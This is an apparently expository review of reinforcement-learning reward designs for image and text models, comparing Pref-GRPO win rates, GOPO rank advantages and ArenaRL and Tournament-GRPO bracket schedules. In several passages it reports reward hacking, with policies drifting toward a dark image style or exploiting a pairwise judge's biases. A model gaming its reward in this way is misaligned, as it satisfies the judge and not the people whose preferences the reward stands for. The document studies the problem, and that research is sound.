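Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates and UnifiedReward with a different judge. To separate the effects of these changes, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which the rewards were win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores, with the higher-scoring image in each pair counted as the winner.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
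|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The first two rows show the effect of converting scores to win rates. Win rates computed from scores can't contain cycles, and they keep the images in each group in the same order. Apart from any exact ties, the conversion therefore changes only the spacing of the rewards. On UniGenBench, it added 0.70 points, and changing the judge added another 5.14. The conversion thus accounts for about an eighth of Pref-GRPO's lead over training on the scores, compared with about a quarter on GenEval and half on the UnifiedReward measure.

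The 0.70-point difference could be due to chance. UniGenBench uses 2,400 images, and if each counted as a single pass or fail, the standard error of a score near 64 would be about one point. Scoring several requirements per image reduces this error somewhat, but results also vary randomly between training runs, and the table doesn't include an estimate of that variation. All six measures moved in the same direction, but they aren't independent confirmations because related scorers judged similar images.

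The effect on the images was clearer. Wang and colleagues report that the dark style was much less pronounced with win rates, even though the scores still came from UnifiedReward. This is the best evidence that converting scores to win rates itself reduces reward hacking, though it is only a visual comparison of examples.

Pref-GRPO's explanation does not fit the arithmetic well, because converting scores to win rates doesn't stop small gaps from becoming large. HPSv2's scores for fox images 3 and 4 differ by 0.0002, and z-scoring alone puts their advantages only 0.08 apart. If HPSv2's scores decided the pairs, the two images would have win rates of 0.67 and 0.33 and advantages of 0.45 and −0.45, a gap more than ten times as large.

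A more likely explanation is that win rates limit the advantage an outlier can get. Suppose one of eight images is much darker than the rest and UnifiedReward gives it a much higher score. Z-scored scores could give it an advantage of up to 2.65, whereas win rates give it 1.53, the same as if its score were only slightly higher than the next best. Win rates therefore reward extremes less, which would slow the drift, but the darkest image would still get the largest advantage. Testing this explanation would require the distribution of scores within groups during training.

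None of the three runs keeps the scores but drops the division by σ, so the experiment also doesn't show whether *GARDO*'s simpler remedy would have lightened the pictures as much. But it weakens that paper's objection that win rates require a preference-based reward model and exhaustive comparisons. Here, a pointwise model scored eight images, and comparing the 28 pairs of scores took almost no compute.

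The gain of 5.14 points from the second row to the third is harder to interpret. UnifiedReward-Think sees two images at once, but it also reasons before answering and was trained differently from UnifiedReward, so the gain could come from any of these differences. Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that comparing images is more reliable than scoring them. A fairer test would have UnifiedReward-Think score each image separately, with the same amount of reasoning, and convert those scores into win rates. If Pref-GRPO still led by several points, side-by-side comparison would explain the lead.

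### Random errors and consistent bias

Wang and colleagues describe win rates as intrinsically robust to small biases. To test this, they reversed each verdict with 10 per cent probability during training, a rate they consider close to the usual rate of human disagreement about images. Performance fell slightly but stayed above that of every model trained on pointwise scores.

Win rates still work well as rewards when the judge makes errors of this kind. Random reversals change a win rate of w to 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.8w, on average. This moves every win rate a fifth of the way towards one half, and z-scoring undoes the shift, just as it does for a uniformly underconfident judge. Single groups become noisier, but the average direction of training hardly changes.

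A bias doesn't average out in this way. Suppose a judge picks the darker of two equally good images, and it compares eight equally good images that differ slightly in brightness. The darkest wins all seven of its comparisons and gets an advantage of 1.53, while the brightest gets −1.53, however small the difference in brightness. The same thing happens on the next prompt, so training keeps pushing the model toward darker images. Reversing a tenth of the verdicts at random would not reveal the bias.

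The claim of robustness holds when the images differ clearly in quality. A judge's slight preference for darker images then changes no verdicts, so it doesn't affect the win rates, although it would still shift pointwise scores a little. But Wang and colleagues introduced Pref-GRPO for groups of very similar images, where a small bias can decide most of the pairs.

Position bias is less likely to change the style of the pictures. An image's place in the sampling order is unrelated to its content, so favouring the first image mostly adds noise, though the amount can be considerable. *Think Before You Score* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, used as an image judge, gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7 per cent of pairs when the order was reversed. Its accuracy was similar in both orders, so the test proposed in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which subtracts one accuracy from the other, would have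 missed most of the problem.

For text generation, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has the judge compare each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. Wang and colleagues describe no such safeguard. Comparing in both orders would not correct a preference for dark images, because the darker image would win both times.

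In a preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), pairwise rewards failed because of the judge's bias about content. The judge compared two solutions to a problem and gave 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. Reward hacking set in faster than in a comparable run where the judge assessed one solution at a time. The policy learned more efficiently to get the judge's preference, but the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

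## GOPO: ranks in place of reward-model scores

In one image experiment, Wang and colleagues converted a scoring model's outputs into win rates without using a judge to make comparisons. GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) is a method for text based on that conversion. A reward model scores each response in the group separately, and the algorithm sorts the responses by score, then discards the scores.

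Choi and colleagues compute the advantage directly from a response's place ρ(i), which is 1 for the highest score and G for the lowest:

$$A_i=2-(\rho(i)-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, the advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29 for the top half, and −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2 for the bottom half. The limits of 2 and −2 correspond to two standard deviations of a z-scored variable. GOPO leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged.

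The case for GOPO, as mentioned earlier, is that reward models train on comparisons and so learn the order of responses better than the distances between them. The loss that they typically minimise, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model, suggests why:

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}}$$

Here s_w is the score of the preferred response and s_l the score of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, so training can exaggerate the difference even when the reward model already orders the pair correctly. Only conflicting verdicts on similar pairs limit the gaps. Choi and colleagues don't measure how badly their reward models distort the gaps, so their evidence is indirect and comes from the training results.

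### What sorting protects against

A rank depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms or squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1, leaves GOPO's advantages unchanged. GRPO's advantages stay the same only when the scores are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant.

The table applies this to four responses with scores of −1, 0, 1 and 4. A developer might use the logistic function to map such scores to between 0 and 1.

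| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Score after the logistic function | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.33 | −0.45 | 0.42 | 1.36 |
| GOPO advantage in both cases | −2.00 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Under GRPO, response 3 has an advantage of zero with the raw scores and a clearly positive one with the squashed scores, although the reward model ranks the responses the same way in both cases. GOPO uses only the ranks, so squashing the scores does not change its advantages. It does not correct a reward model that ranks the responses in the wrong order, for example because it scores long answers too highly.

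The idea comes from evolution strategies, the older methods whose centred ranks were mentioned earlier. They measure the performance, or fitness, of randomly altered copies of a model and move the parameters towards the copies that did well. If the raw fitness values are used as weights, one extreme value can dominate the update. The 2012 paper *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* warns that extreme values can also make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. The remedy, called fitness shaping, replaces the fitness values with numbers that depend on rank.

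Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, use fitness shaping to get the same invariance as GOPO, but their weights are not evenly spaced. For eight copies, their formula gives about 0.37 to the best, 0.16 to the second, 0.03 to the third and −0.06 to the fourth, while the bottom four all get −0.125. The invariance comes from using ranks, and the spacing is a separate choice. Wierstra and colleagues found that the spacing mattered little in their experiments, and that weights rising linearly with rank, as GOPO's do, would also work.

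*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied rank transformation to training neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. The paper reports that the transformation removes the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to get stuck in a poor solution early in training.

These successes only partly carry over to GOPO, because GRPO's z-scoring already provides some of the benefit. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) presents ranking and z-scoring as alternative forms of fitness shaping, both of which keep the update size under control regardless of the scale of the fitness values. Z-scoring also limits outliers, since no z-score in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. If the scores follow a bell curve, GRPO gives the best response about 1.58 on average, so GOPO's fixed value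 of 2 usually reinforces it more strongly.

### Summaries and chat

Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, once with GOPO and once with GRPO. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt. The models learned to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset or to answer chat prompts from UltraChat. Skywork, an open reward model built on Qwen3-8B, scored the responses, except in the smallest model's chat training, which used a model called QRM.

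The average reward was higher with GOPO throughout training, on both the training prompts and held-out validation prompts. Although GOPO discards the scores, a policy that keeps moving towards higher-ranked responses will also get higher scores. The higher reward doesn't establish that the responses are better, because the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the measurement.

For a more independent test, GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies at the same training step. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won the majority of them won the comparison. Choi and colleagues randomised the order of the responses and repeated the test at several points in training and at three sampling temperatures, which control how random the responses are. The next table summarises GOPO's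 win rates, where 0.5 means the two methods are level.

| Model and task | Average | Range | Average at the last step | Results below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.56 | 0 of 30 |
| 1.7B, chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.52 | 8 of 30 |
| 4B, summaries | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.51 | 5 of 30 |
| 4B, chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.54 | 4 of 30 |
| 8B, summaries | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.56 | 0 of 24 |
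| 8B, chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.57 | 5 of 24 |

GOPO has a modest lead, which is clearest for summaries by the smallest and largest models. Choi and colleagues claim that the GOPO policy is "guaranteed to either tie or win" whenever training stops, but the 22 results below 0.5 don't support a guarantee. The results are also noisy. With the 8B chat model at the middle temperature, the win rate drops from 0.54 at step 25 to 0.46 at step 50, then rises to 0.56 by step 75. The published confidence intervals cover variation from repeated sampling of the trained policies, but not variation between training runs.

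The claim about speed is stronger. For each pair of runs, Choi and colleagues found the step where GOPO's validation reward matched GRPO's best. They then had GPT-5 compare that early GOPO policy with the final GRPO policy.

| Model and task | Step at which GOPO matches GRPO's best reward | Win rate against the final GRPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 250 | 0.52 |
| 4B, summaries | 125 | 0.50 |
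| 4B, chat | 175 | 0.52 |
| 8B, summaries | 100 | 0.52 |
| 8B, chat | 125 | 0.53 |

The smallest model trained for 500 steps and the largest for 200, so GOPO caught up after about half of the training, or slightly more for 8B chat. A third task used a more objective measure, IFEval, which is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a limit on length. The 1.7B model reached higher scores on it with GOPO, and at earlier steps. This comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates the scores of both methods.

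### Larger steps

GOPO differs from GRPO in the size of its advantages as well as their spacing. Z-scored advantages always have a mean square of 1. GOPO's advantages have a mean square of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

For eight responses, the mean squared advantage is 1.71, and its square root is 1.31. GOPO's advantages are therefore 1.31 times as large as GRPO's in root mean square, the measure of size that affects the length of an update. This factor was 1.49 for the four Lisbon plans, and it falls towards 1.15 as the group grows.

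Choi and colleagues derive this formula and prove that the expected squared length of the gradient's random part is proportional to it. They also point out that for small updates, KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's, grows with the square of the step, so one GOPO update moves the policy about 1.71 times as far by this measure. Their plots for the summarisation task show the steeper rise in KL divergence that this predicts. They attribute GOPO's faster progress partly to the larger gradient.

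But multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would also enlarge the gradient, without replacing the scores with ranks. Both methods used a learning rate of one millionth, so the experiment didn't hold the size of the steps constant and can't show that the ranks caused the improvement. The paper does set a KL budget, but uses it to decide how long to train models of different sizes. The limit was the 1.7B model's KL divergence after 500 steps, and training of the larger models stopped when the GOPO policy reached it. Since GRPO's divergence rises more slowly, the GRPO policy used for comparison at that step had probably diverged less.

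In fitness shaping, Wierstra and colleagues guard against this problem by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, so that choosing different weights doesn't also change the learning rate. For eight responses, the absolute values of GOPO's weights add up to 9.14, compared with 6.98 for the same ranks after z-scoring.

If GOPO moved along GRPO's path 1.31 times as fast, it would reach GRPO's final reward after 76 per cent of the steps, whatever the shape of the reward curve. That would be step 382 for the 1.7B summariser and step 153 for the 8B one, but GOPO got there at steps 250 and 100. On this simple account, the factor of 1.31 explains only part of GOPO's lead, and a good deal remains that the ranks could explain.

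The effect of the constant factor of 1.31 also depends on the optimiser. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the factor largely cancels out. If Choi and colleagues used Adam, the factor would act mainly through the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Larger advantages make that penalty relatively weaker, as if its coefficient were 76 per cent as large. The policy could then settle at a higher reward, further from the reference model, and would pass GRPO's best reward well before the 76 per cent mark.

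The win rates over time are ambiguous too. A lead that comes only from speed should fade as the slower method catches up. This happens with the 4B summariser, where GOPO's win rate averages 0.57 over the first three checkpoints and 0.50 over the last three. But in 8B chat, GOPO's win rate is higher at the end than at the beginning. Either a weaker penalty or better advantages could produce such a lasting lead.

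Two simple checks would separate these explanations. The first is z-scoring the ranks, which keeps their even spacing but removes the extra size. The second is plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence instead of training steps. If GOPO's curve still lay above GRPO's, its better results would come from the direction of the updates, not their size.

An appendix to the GOPO paper gives a further argument for GOPO's stability with large groups. It shows that GOPO's gradient can't exceed 2C, where C is the largest gradient that a single response can contribute. For GRPO it derives a bound that grows with the square root of log G, where G is the group size, and concludes that GRPO's gradient tends to grow with the group. But a growing upper bound doesn't show that the gradient itself grows. The mean square of z-scored advantages is 1, so their average absolute value is at most 1, and GRPO's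 gradient can't exceed C at any group size. The same reasoning limits GOPO's gradient to CG/(G − 1), which is slightly higher than C but doesn't grow with G either.

### Outliers and near ties

As with the Lisbon plans, ranks can reward a poor response for being slightly less poor than the others. In one TL;DR post from the GOPO paper, someone who gets headaches on a diet mentions that they haven't given up coffee. Several of the summaries wrongly say the person has ruled out or avoids caffeine. Suppose only one of eight summaries gets this right and scores 3 points above the rest, whose scores are within 0.1 of each other. GOPO gives that summary an advantage of 2, however large its lead, and gives the runner-up 1.43, even though it repeats the mistake.

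A larger score difference is also better evidence that the two responses are in the right order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 3 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response 95 per cent of the time, while a difference of 0.1 means they would prefer it 52.5 per cent of the time. The reward model may exaggerate both figures, but the order is still more likely to be wrong when the scores are close. GOPO still spaces the two pairs equally.

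Choi and colleagues don't say what happens when responses have exactly equal scores. Their formula requires a different rank for every response, so the sorting procedure has to put tied responses in some order. This does no harm if two tied responses are identical, because both advantages apply to the same text and only their sum matters. But if the responses differ, training favors one over the other with no basis in their scores.

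Ties are rare with a reward model that outputs long decimals, but they would be common with right-or-wrong rewards. If seven of eight answers were right, GOPO would give three of the right ones a negative advantage. If all eight were right, GRPO would make no update, while GOPO would still assign advantages from 2 to −2. The GOPO paper recommends the method only for tasks without verifiable answers, where this problem doesn't arise in the same way. Giving tied responses the average of their ranks would fix the problem. In the first example, the seven right answers would each get 0.29 and the wrong one −2. Yu counts ties as one half, which is equivalent, and proves that the resulting advantages are still invariant to increasing transformations.

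### Later comparisons and rivals

The results of an outside test were unfavorable to GOPO. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on open-ended questions with several reward methods, using groups of eight, and averaged the results over four chat and writing benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.77 | 38.28 |
| GOPO | 53.53 | 34.85 |
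| Ranks from pairwise verdicts | 61.49 | 47.67 |

GOPO trails GRPO by 1.2 points on one model and 3.4 on the other, but the comparison isn't like for like. GRPO z-scored a single overall score that an LLM judge gave each response, while GOPO ranked responses by the sum of their scores on several separate criteria. Neither set of scores came from a reward model trained on preferences, so the result doesn't test the argument about how such models learn. It does suggest that replacing poor scores with ranks doesn't always fix them. The third method also trains on ranks but takes them from direct comparisons, and it beats GOPO by 8 and 13 points. The source of the ranking seems to have mattered far more here than whether training kept the magnitudes of the scores. The same LLM served as judge in training and in the benchmarks, which may have inflated the results of methods that learned its preferences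 well.

*RankBuffer* (2026), which ranks responses using stored earlier ones, also spaces its rewards evenly from −1 to 1. It then applies GRPO's usual normalisation, so its advantages don't have the extra size that GOPO's do. A separate reward for correct formatting can change the spacing.

*ODRPO* (2026) deals with scores with only a few levels, such as 1 to 5, where ties are unavoidable. It breaks the scale into pass-or-fail questions (is the score at least 2, at least 3, and so on) and bases the advantage on how many responses in the group pass each one. Responses with the same score then get the same advantage.

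Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, keep the sizes of the gaps but discount those that they have reason to doubt. They use a small set of responses with known rewards to estimate how wrong an LLM judge tends to be, and turn each of its assessments into an interval with a midpoint c and a half-width h. The advantage adds up the differences between midpoints, with a smaller weight for wider intervals:

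$$A_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

The constant λ sets how quickly the weight falls as the intervals widen. If every interval shrinks to a point, all the weights are 1 and the formula gives the Dr. GRPO advantage.

In an example from the paper, three responses have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, but the first interval is wide, and the second response is actually slightly better than the first. Subtracting the mean from the midpoints gives the second response an advantage of −0.007. The weighting reduces the influence of the uncertain first response, which raises the second response's advantage to 0.003. GOPO would give the three responses 2, 0 and −2, however wide the first interval was. Lee and colleagues report that their method's average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was 5.2 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing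 method that also learned from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled prompts. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the margin was 7.0 per cent. Someone has to supply the known rewards for their method, whereas GOPO doesn't need them.

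## ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO: rankings from an incomplete set of matches

A round robin takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen, and the judge has to make that many for every prompt in every training step. Each comparison also takes more compute when the policy is an agent, a model that searches the web or calls other tools over many steps, because the judge may have to read two long records of searches and reasoning.

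A knockout bracket needs only G − 1 matches, since each match eliminates one response and only one survives, but most pairs of responses are never compared. ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO both train on bracket results, but they make up for the missing matches in different ways. ArenaRL first estimates how good each response is and uses the estimates to arrange the bracket. Tournament-GRPO runs several randomly drawn brackets and counts the wins.

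### How ArenaRL ranks a group

Zhang and colleagues use the language model Qwen3-Max as the judge. It reads both responses in full, including the reasoning and tool calls that led to the final answer, and scores each against a rubric. It does this twice, swapping their order the second time to counter position bias. ArenaRL adds each response's two scores, and the response with the higher total wins.

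The first stage is seeding. The policy generates one response, the anchor, by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and generates the others by random sampling. The judge compares each of the others with the anchor, which gives both responses a score. The anchor's final score is its average over these comparisons. ArenaRL then sorts the group by score, and the best response becomes seed 1.

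The second stage is a single-elimination bracket. With eight responses, the first-round matches are 1–8, 3–6, 4–5 and 2–7, so the top two seeds cannot meet before the final. The round in which a response loses determines its approximate rank. The winner is first, the losing finalist second, the losing semi-finalists third and fourth, and the first-round losers fifth to eighth. ArenaRL orders responses that lost in the same round by their average score, which includes the seeding score. It then converts the ranks into the evenly spaced rewards described earlier, which give advantages from 1.53 down to −1.53 in a group of eight.

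The two stages together take 2G − 2 comparisons, or 14 for a group of eight and 30 for a group of sixteen. For a group of four, the seeded bracket takes as many comparisons as a round robin, six. Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls, so ArenaRL calls the judge 28 times for a group of eight, as often as a round robin that judges each pair once.

ArenaRL uses the sizes of the judge's scores, although rank rewards are supposed to depend only on which response the judge prefers. In a bracket of eight, the seven verdicts settle the order of 12 of the 28 pairs, either directly or through a chain, as when A beats C and C beats F. In another 9 pairs, no chain connects the two responses, and the one that got further ranks higher. Average scores decide the last 7 pairs, 6 of which are in the bottom half of the group. For those 7 pairs, the judge's scores have to be comparable between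 separate calls, as in pointwise scoring. Comparing every response with the same anchor should help.

### One wrong verdict in a bracket of eight

Suppose eight travel plans are ranked from A, the best, to H, the worst. Summed over both presentation orders, the judge's scores are normally 16 points for A, 15 for B, 14 for C and so on down to 9 for H, whatever the opponent, so the seeding is correct. The table shows the results if every verdict in the bracket is right, and if the judge makes one mistake in the first round, giving G 14 points and B 13.

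| | Every verdict right | G wrongly beats B |
|---|---|---|
| First-round winners | A, C, D, B | A, C, D, G |
| Semi-finals | A beats C, B beats D | A beats C, D beats G |
| Final | A beats B | A beats D |
| Final order | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | A, D, C, G, B, E, F, H |

Without the mistake, the bracket and the tie-breaks recover the true order from 14 comparisons. The mistake drops B from second place to fifth, and its advantage from 1.09 to −0.22. B's average score puts it ahead of the other first-round losers, but a first-round loser cannot finish in the top half. G climbs from seventh to fourth, with an advantage of 0.22, and D moves up to second because it never had to face B. Training therefore makes the second-best plan less likely and the second-worst more likely.

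In a round robin, the same mistake would change one of B's seven results from a win to a loss. B would still beat five plans, and its z-scored win rate would give it an advantage of 0.73, compared with −0.73 for G. The mistake does less damage here because B's other six verdicts each count as much as the wrong one, whereas a first-round loss in a bracket also removes later matches that B could have won.

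A seeding error can do as much harm even when every verdict in the bracket is right. If B gets only 8 points in its comparison with the anchor, it becomes seed 8, correctly loses to A in the first round, and finishes fifth. An unseeded bracket carries the same risk because the draw is random. If the verdicts are right, the best of eight responses always wins, but the second-best has a three in seven chance of meeting it before the final.

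### Five schedules compared

Zhang and colleagues tested five schedules on Open-Travel, a benchmark of 250 travel requests in Chinese. The requests fall into five categories, such as finding places near a location or planning a trip of several days. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, which had first been trained on 2,600 worked examples. All five runs used groups of eight. To test the policy, two LLM judges compared its plans with reference plans from stronger commercial models. The score is the share of untied comparisons that the policy won, and is separate from the win rates used as training rewards.

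| Schedule | Comparisons per group | Open-Travel score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4 |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

The anchor-only schedule stops after seeding. Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes a response after its second loss. The Swiss system, which comes from chess, eliminates no responses. Each round pairs responses with the same record so far, and the final order is set by number of wins, with ties broken by the Buchholz score described earlier. ArenaRL's version runs about log₂ G rounds, so a group of eight responses plays three rounds of four matches.

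The scores only weakly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that seeded elimination is almost as accurate as a round robin while using half the comparisons. With 250 requests, the standard error of a score near 32 is about 3 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The true difference between the two methods could easily be zero, or several points in either direction.

The ranking of the schedules also depends heavily on one category. On Search (finding nearby places), seeded elimination scored 69.9 and the Swiss system 43.0. Averaged over the other four categories, seeded elimination scored lowest of the five schedules, at 23.2, compared with 24.5 for the round robin and 24.6 for the Swiss system. Either seeding helps with searches in particular, or the model in that run happened to learn them well.

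Research on sports tournaments gives reason to doubt that seeded elimination is better than the Swiss system. In *The efficacy of tournament designs*, Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021) simulated tournaments of 32 players under six assumptions about how often the stronger player wins. They compared a five-round Swiss system with a knockout in which losers play on for the lower places, so both formats had 80 matches. The Swiss system put fewer pairs of players in the wrong order in 56 to 94 per cent of the simulations, depending on the assumption. Seeding made the other formats up to 10 per cent more accurate when the organisers knew the true ranking, but at most 3 per cent when they relied on realistic ratings.

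These results don't transfer directly, because ArenaRL's seeding consists of seven new comparisons of the responses themselves rather than a guess based on past form. The seeding scores are also used again to break ties. Sziklai and colleagues also found that the formats were about equally good at picking the winner. The Swiss system does better on the rest of the ranking, and training uses the whole ranking. A knockout bracket identifies the best response but orders the bottom four only by their scores.

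The Swiss system ranks responses in the middle of the field least accurately. After three rounds with eight responses and no draws, one response has three wins, three have two, three have one, and one has none. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, cite a benchmark case in which the stronger player always wins, and even then three rounds correctly rank only the first and last of eight players. More rounds improve the ranking. *PsychePass* (2026), which evaluates language models as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking of the models as a round robin, at about twice the efficiency.

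Evenly spaced rewards ignore that the middle places are less reliable. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, account for this when training agents to fix software. Their judge compares every pair in groups of up to four attempts and follows a Swiss-style schedule in larger groups. They fit a Bradley–Terry strength to each attempt, and any attempt within half a standard deviation of the mean gets no extra reward or penalty. With this reward added to the usual one for passing the software's tests, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7 per cent of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 32.1 per cent without it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the middle attempts.

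### ArenaRL against GRPO

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared seeded elimination with GRPO and its variant GSPO, both of which used pointwise scores from the same judge. Open-DeepResearch is a set of 100 requests for research reports, scored the same way as Open-Travel. The writing score is an average over three public benchmarks.

| Training method | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | Valid reports | Writing |
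|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.17 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.60 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21% | 73.03 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.30 |

The gaps are far too large to be chance, but they don't measure the effect of replacing scores with rankings. The pointwise judge saw only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls. The tests assess these too, for example with separate marks for the research plan and tool use, so ArenaRL trained the policy on more of what the tests measure. A GRPO run whose judge scores the full record would show how much of the lead comes from the comparisons. ArenaRL still led by 6.7 points on the writing tasks, which don't involve tools, so access to the tool calls can't be the whole explanation.

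The research scores also call for caution because they count only valid reports, and many attempts filled the model's context window before producing an answer. GRPO's score of 25.2 therefore comes from 17 reports, and ArenaRL's 64.3 from 99. ArenaRL's clearest achievement on this benchmark may be that it trained the policy to finish its reports.

Qwen3-Max was the judge in training and one of the two judges in these tests, alongside Claude-4-Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gains don't just reflect one judge's preferences, since the LLM evaluations agreed with human ones in 73.9 per cent of cases. But the LLM judges could still have tended to favour ArenaRL in the cases where they disagreed with humans. Separate results from Claude-4-Sonnet would be a more direct check.

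Group size affected the score much more than the choice of schedule did. With seeded elimination, the Open-Travel score was 20.8 for groups of two, 32.5 for groups of eight and 41.8 for groups of sixteen, the size used in the main experiment. The best argument for the bracket is that it allows larger groups with little extra judging. A seeded bracket of sixteen takes about as many comparisons (30) as the round robin of eight, but it scored 41.8 rather than 32.9. The policy did have to write twice as many responses.

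In another experiment, training started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B model, without the worked examples. Its score on Search rose from 0 to 71 in 160 steps. Rank rewards favour a response for being slightly less poor than others, which was a drawback in the earlier examples. But when a model can't yet do the task, a slightly less poor attempt may be all it has to learn from.

### Points from repeated tournaments

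Tournament-GRPO shuffles the eight responses instead of seeding them, plays a knockout bracket, and gives one point for each win. The winner gets 3 points, the losing finalist gets 2, the losing semi-finalists get 1 each, and the other four get 0. It then reshuffles and plays again, up to eight times in the experiments, and adds up the points.

Running another knockout with a new draw is a sensible use of extra judge calls. In simulations by Sziklai and colleagues, playing every knockout match three times improved the ranking by less than 8 per cent, while two knockouts with different draws gave a more accurate ranking with fewer matches.

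A second format uses heats, in which the judge reads four responses at once and picks two to advance. Two heats reduce the group from eight to four, and a third reduces it to two, so a tournament takes three judge calls instead of seven.

Tournament-GRPO uses min–max scaling, which subtracts the group's lowest total from every total and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so the rewards run from 0 to 1. The scaling matters only because there is also a reward of 1 for following the required format, and it determines how much the tournament counts relative to that reward. When all eight responses follow the format, z-scoring undoes the scaling, so it has no effect on the advantages.

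#### Between a rank and a win rate

The points from a single bracket are a coarse ranking, because they depend only on how far a response got. Over many shuffled brackets, a response meets many opponents, and its average becomes more like a win rate. Suppose the verdicts fit one ordering and a response is better than m of its seven rivals. Its average number of points per bracket is then

$$\frac{m}{7}+\frac{1}{35}\binom{m}{3}+\mathbb{1}(m=7)$$

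The first term is the chance of winning the first match, which equals the response's round-robin win rate. The second is the chance of also winning the semi-final, which requires the response to be the best of the four in its half of the bracket. There are 35 possible sets of three rivals in that half, and the binomial coefficient counts the sets that contain only weaker responses. The last term is the point for winning the final, which always goes to the best response. Points are therefore a win rate plus a bonus for reaching the later rounds, and most of that bonus goes to the top-ranked responses.

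The table shows the advantages that result from z-scoring these averages, with the corresponding calculation for heats of four.

| Place | Round-robin win rate | Bracket points | Points from heats of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.32 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
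| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

Brackets push the policy mainly towards the best response, as do the uneven weights that Wierstra and colleagues used in evolution strategies. Heats of four treat the best two responses alike, because both always advance, and likewise the worst two. Even with unlimited repeats, both formats would train the policy somewhat differently from the round-robin win rate, so they are not just ways to estimate it with fewer matches.

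With few repeats, luck in the draw matters too. In a single bracket, the second-best response has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round. If they meet, it gets no points and an advantage of −0.83, the same as the worst response. Because the draw is random, over many groups it doesn't favour any response. When a schedule chooses opponents by their results so far, a response's raw win rate also depends on which opponents it faced, so *Reasoning Arena* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry strengths instead.

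An example in *Tournament-GRPO* shows how inconsistent the verdicts can be. Eight responses to a request for a research methodology competed in two brackets, and the highest total was 3 points out of a possible 6. The winner of each bracket must therefore have lost its first match in the other. A judge whose verdicts fit a single ordering would have picked the same winner twice.

### Results on Deep Research Bench

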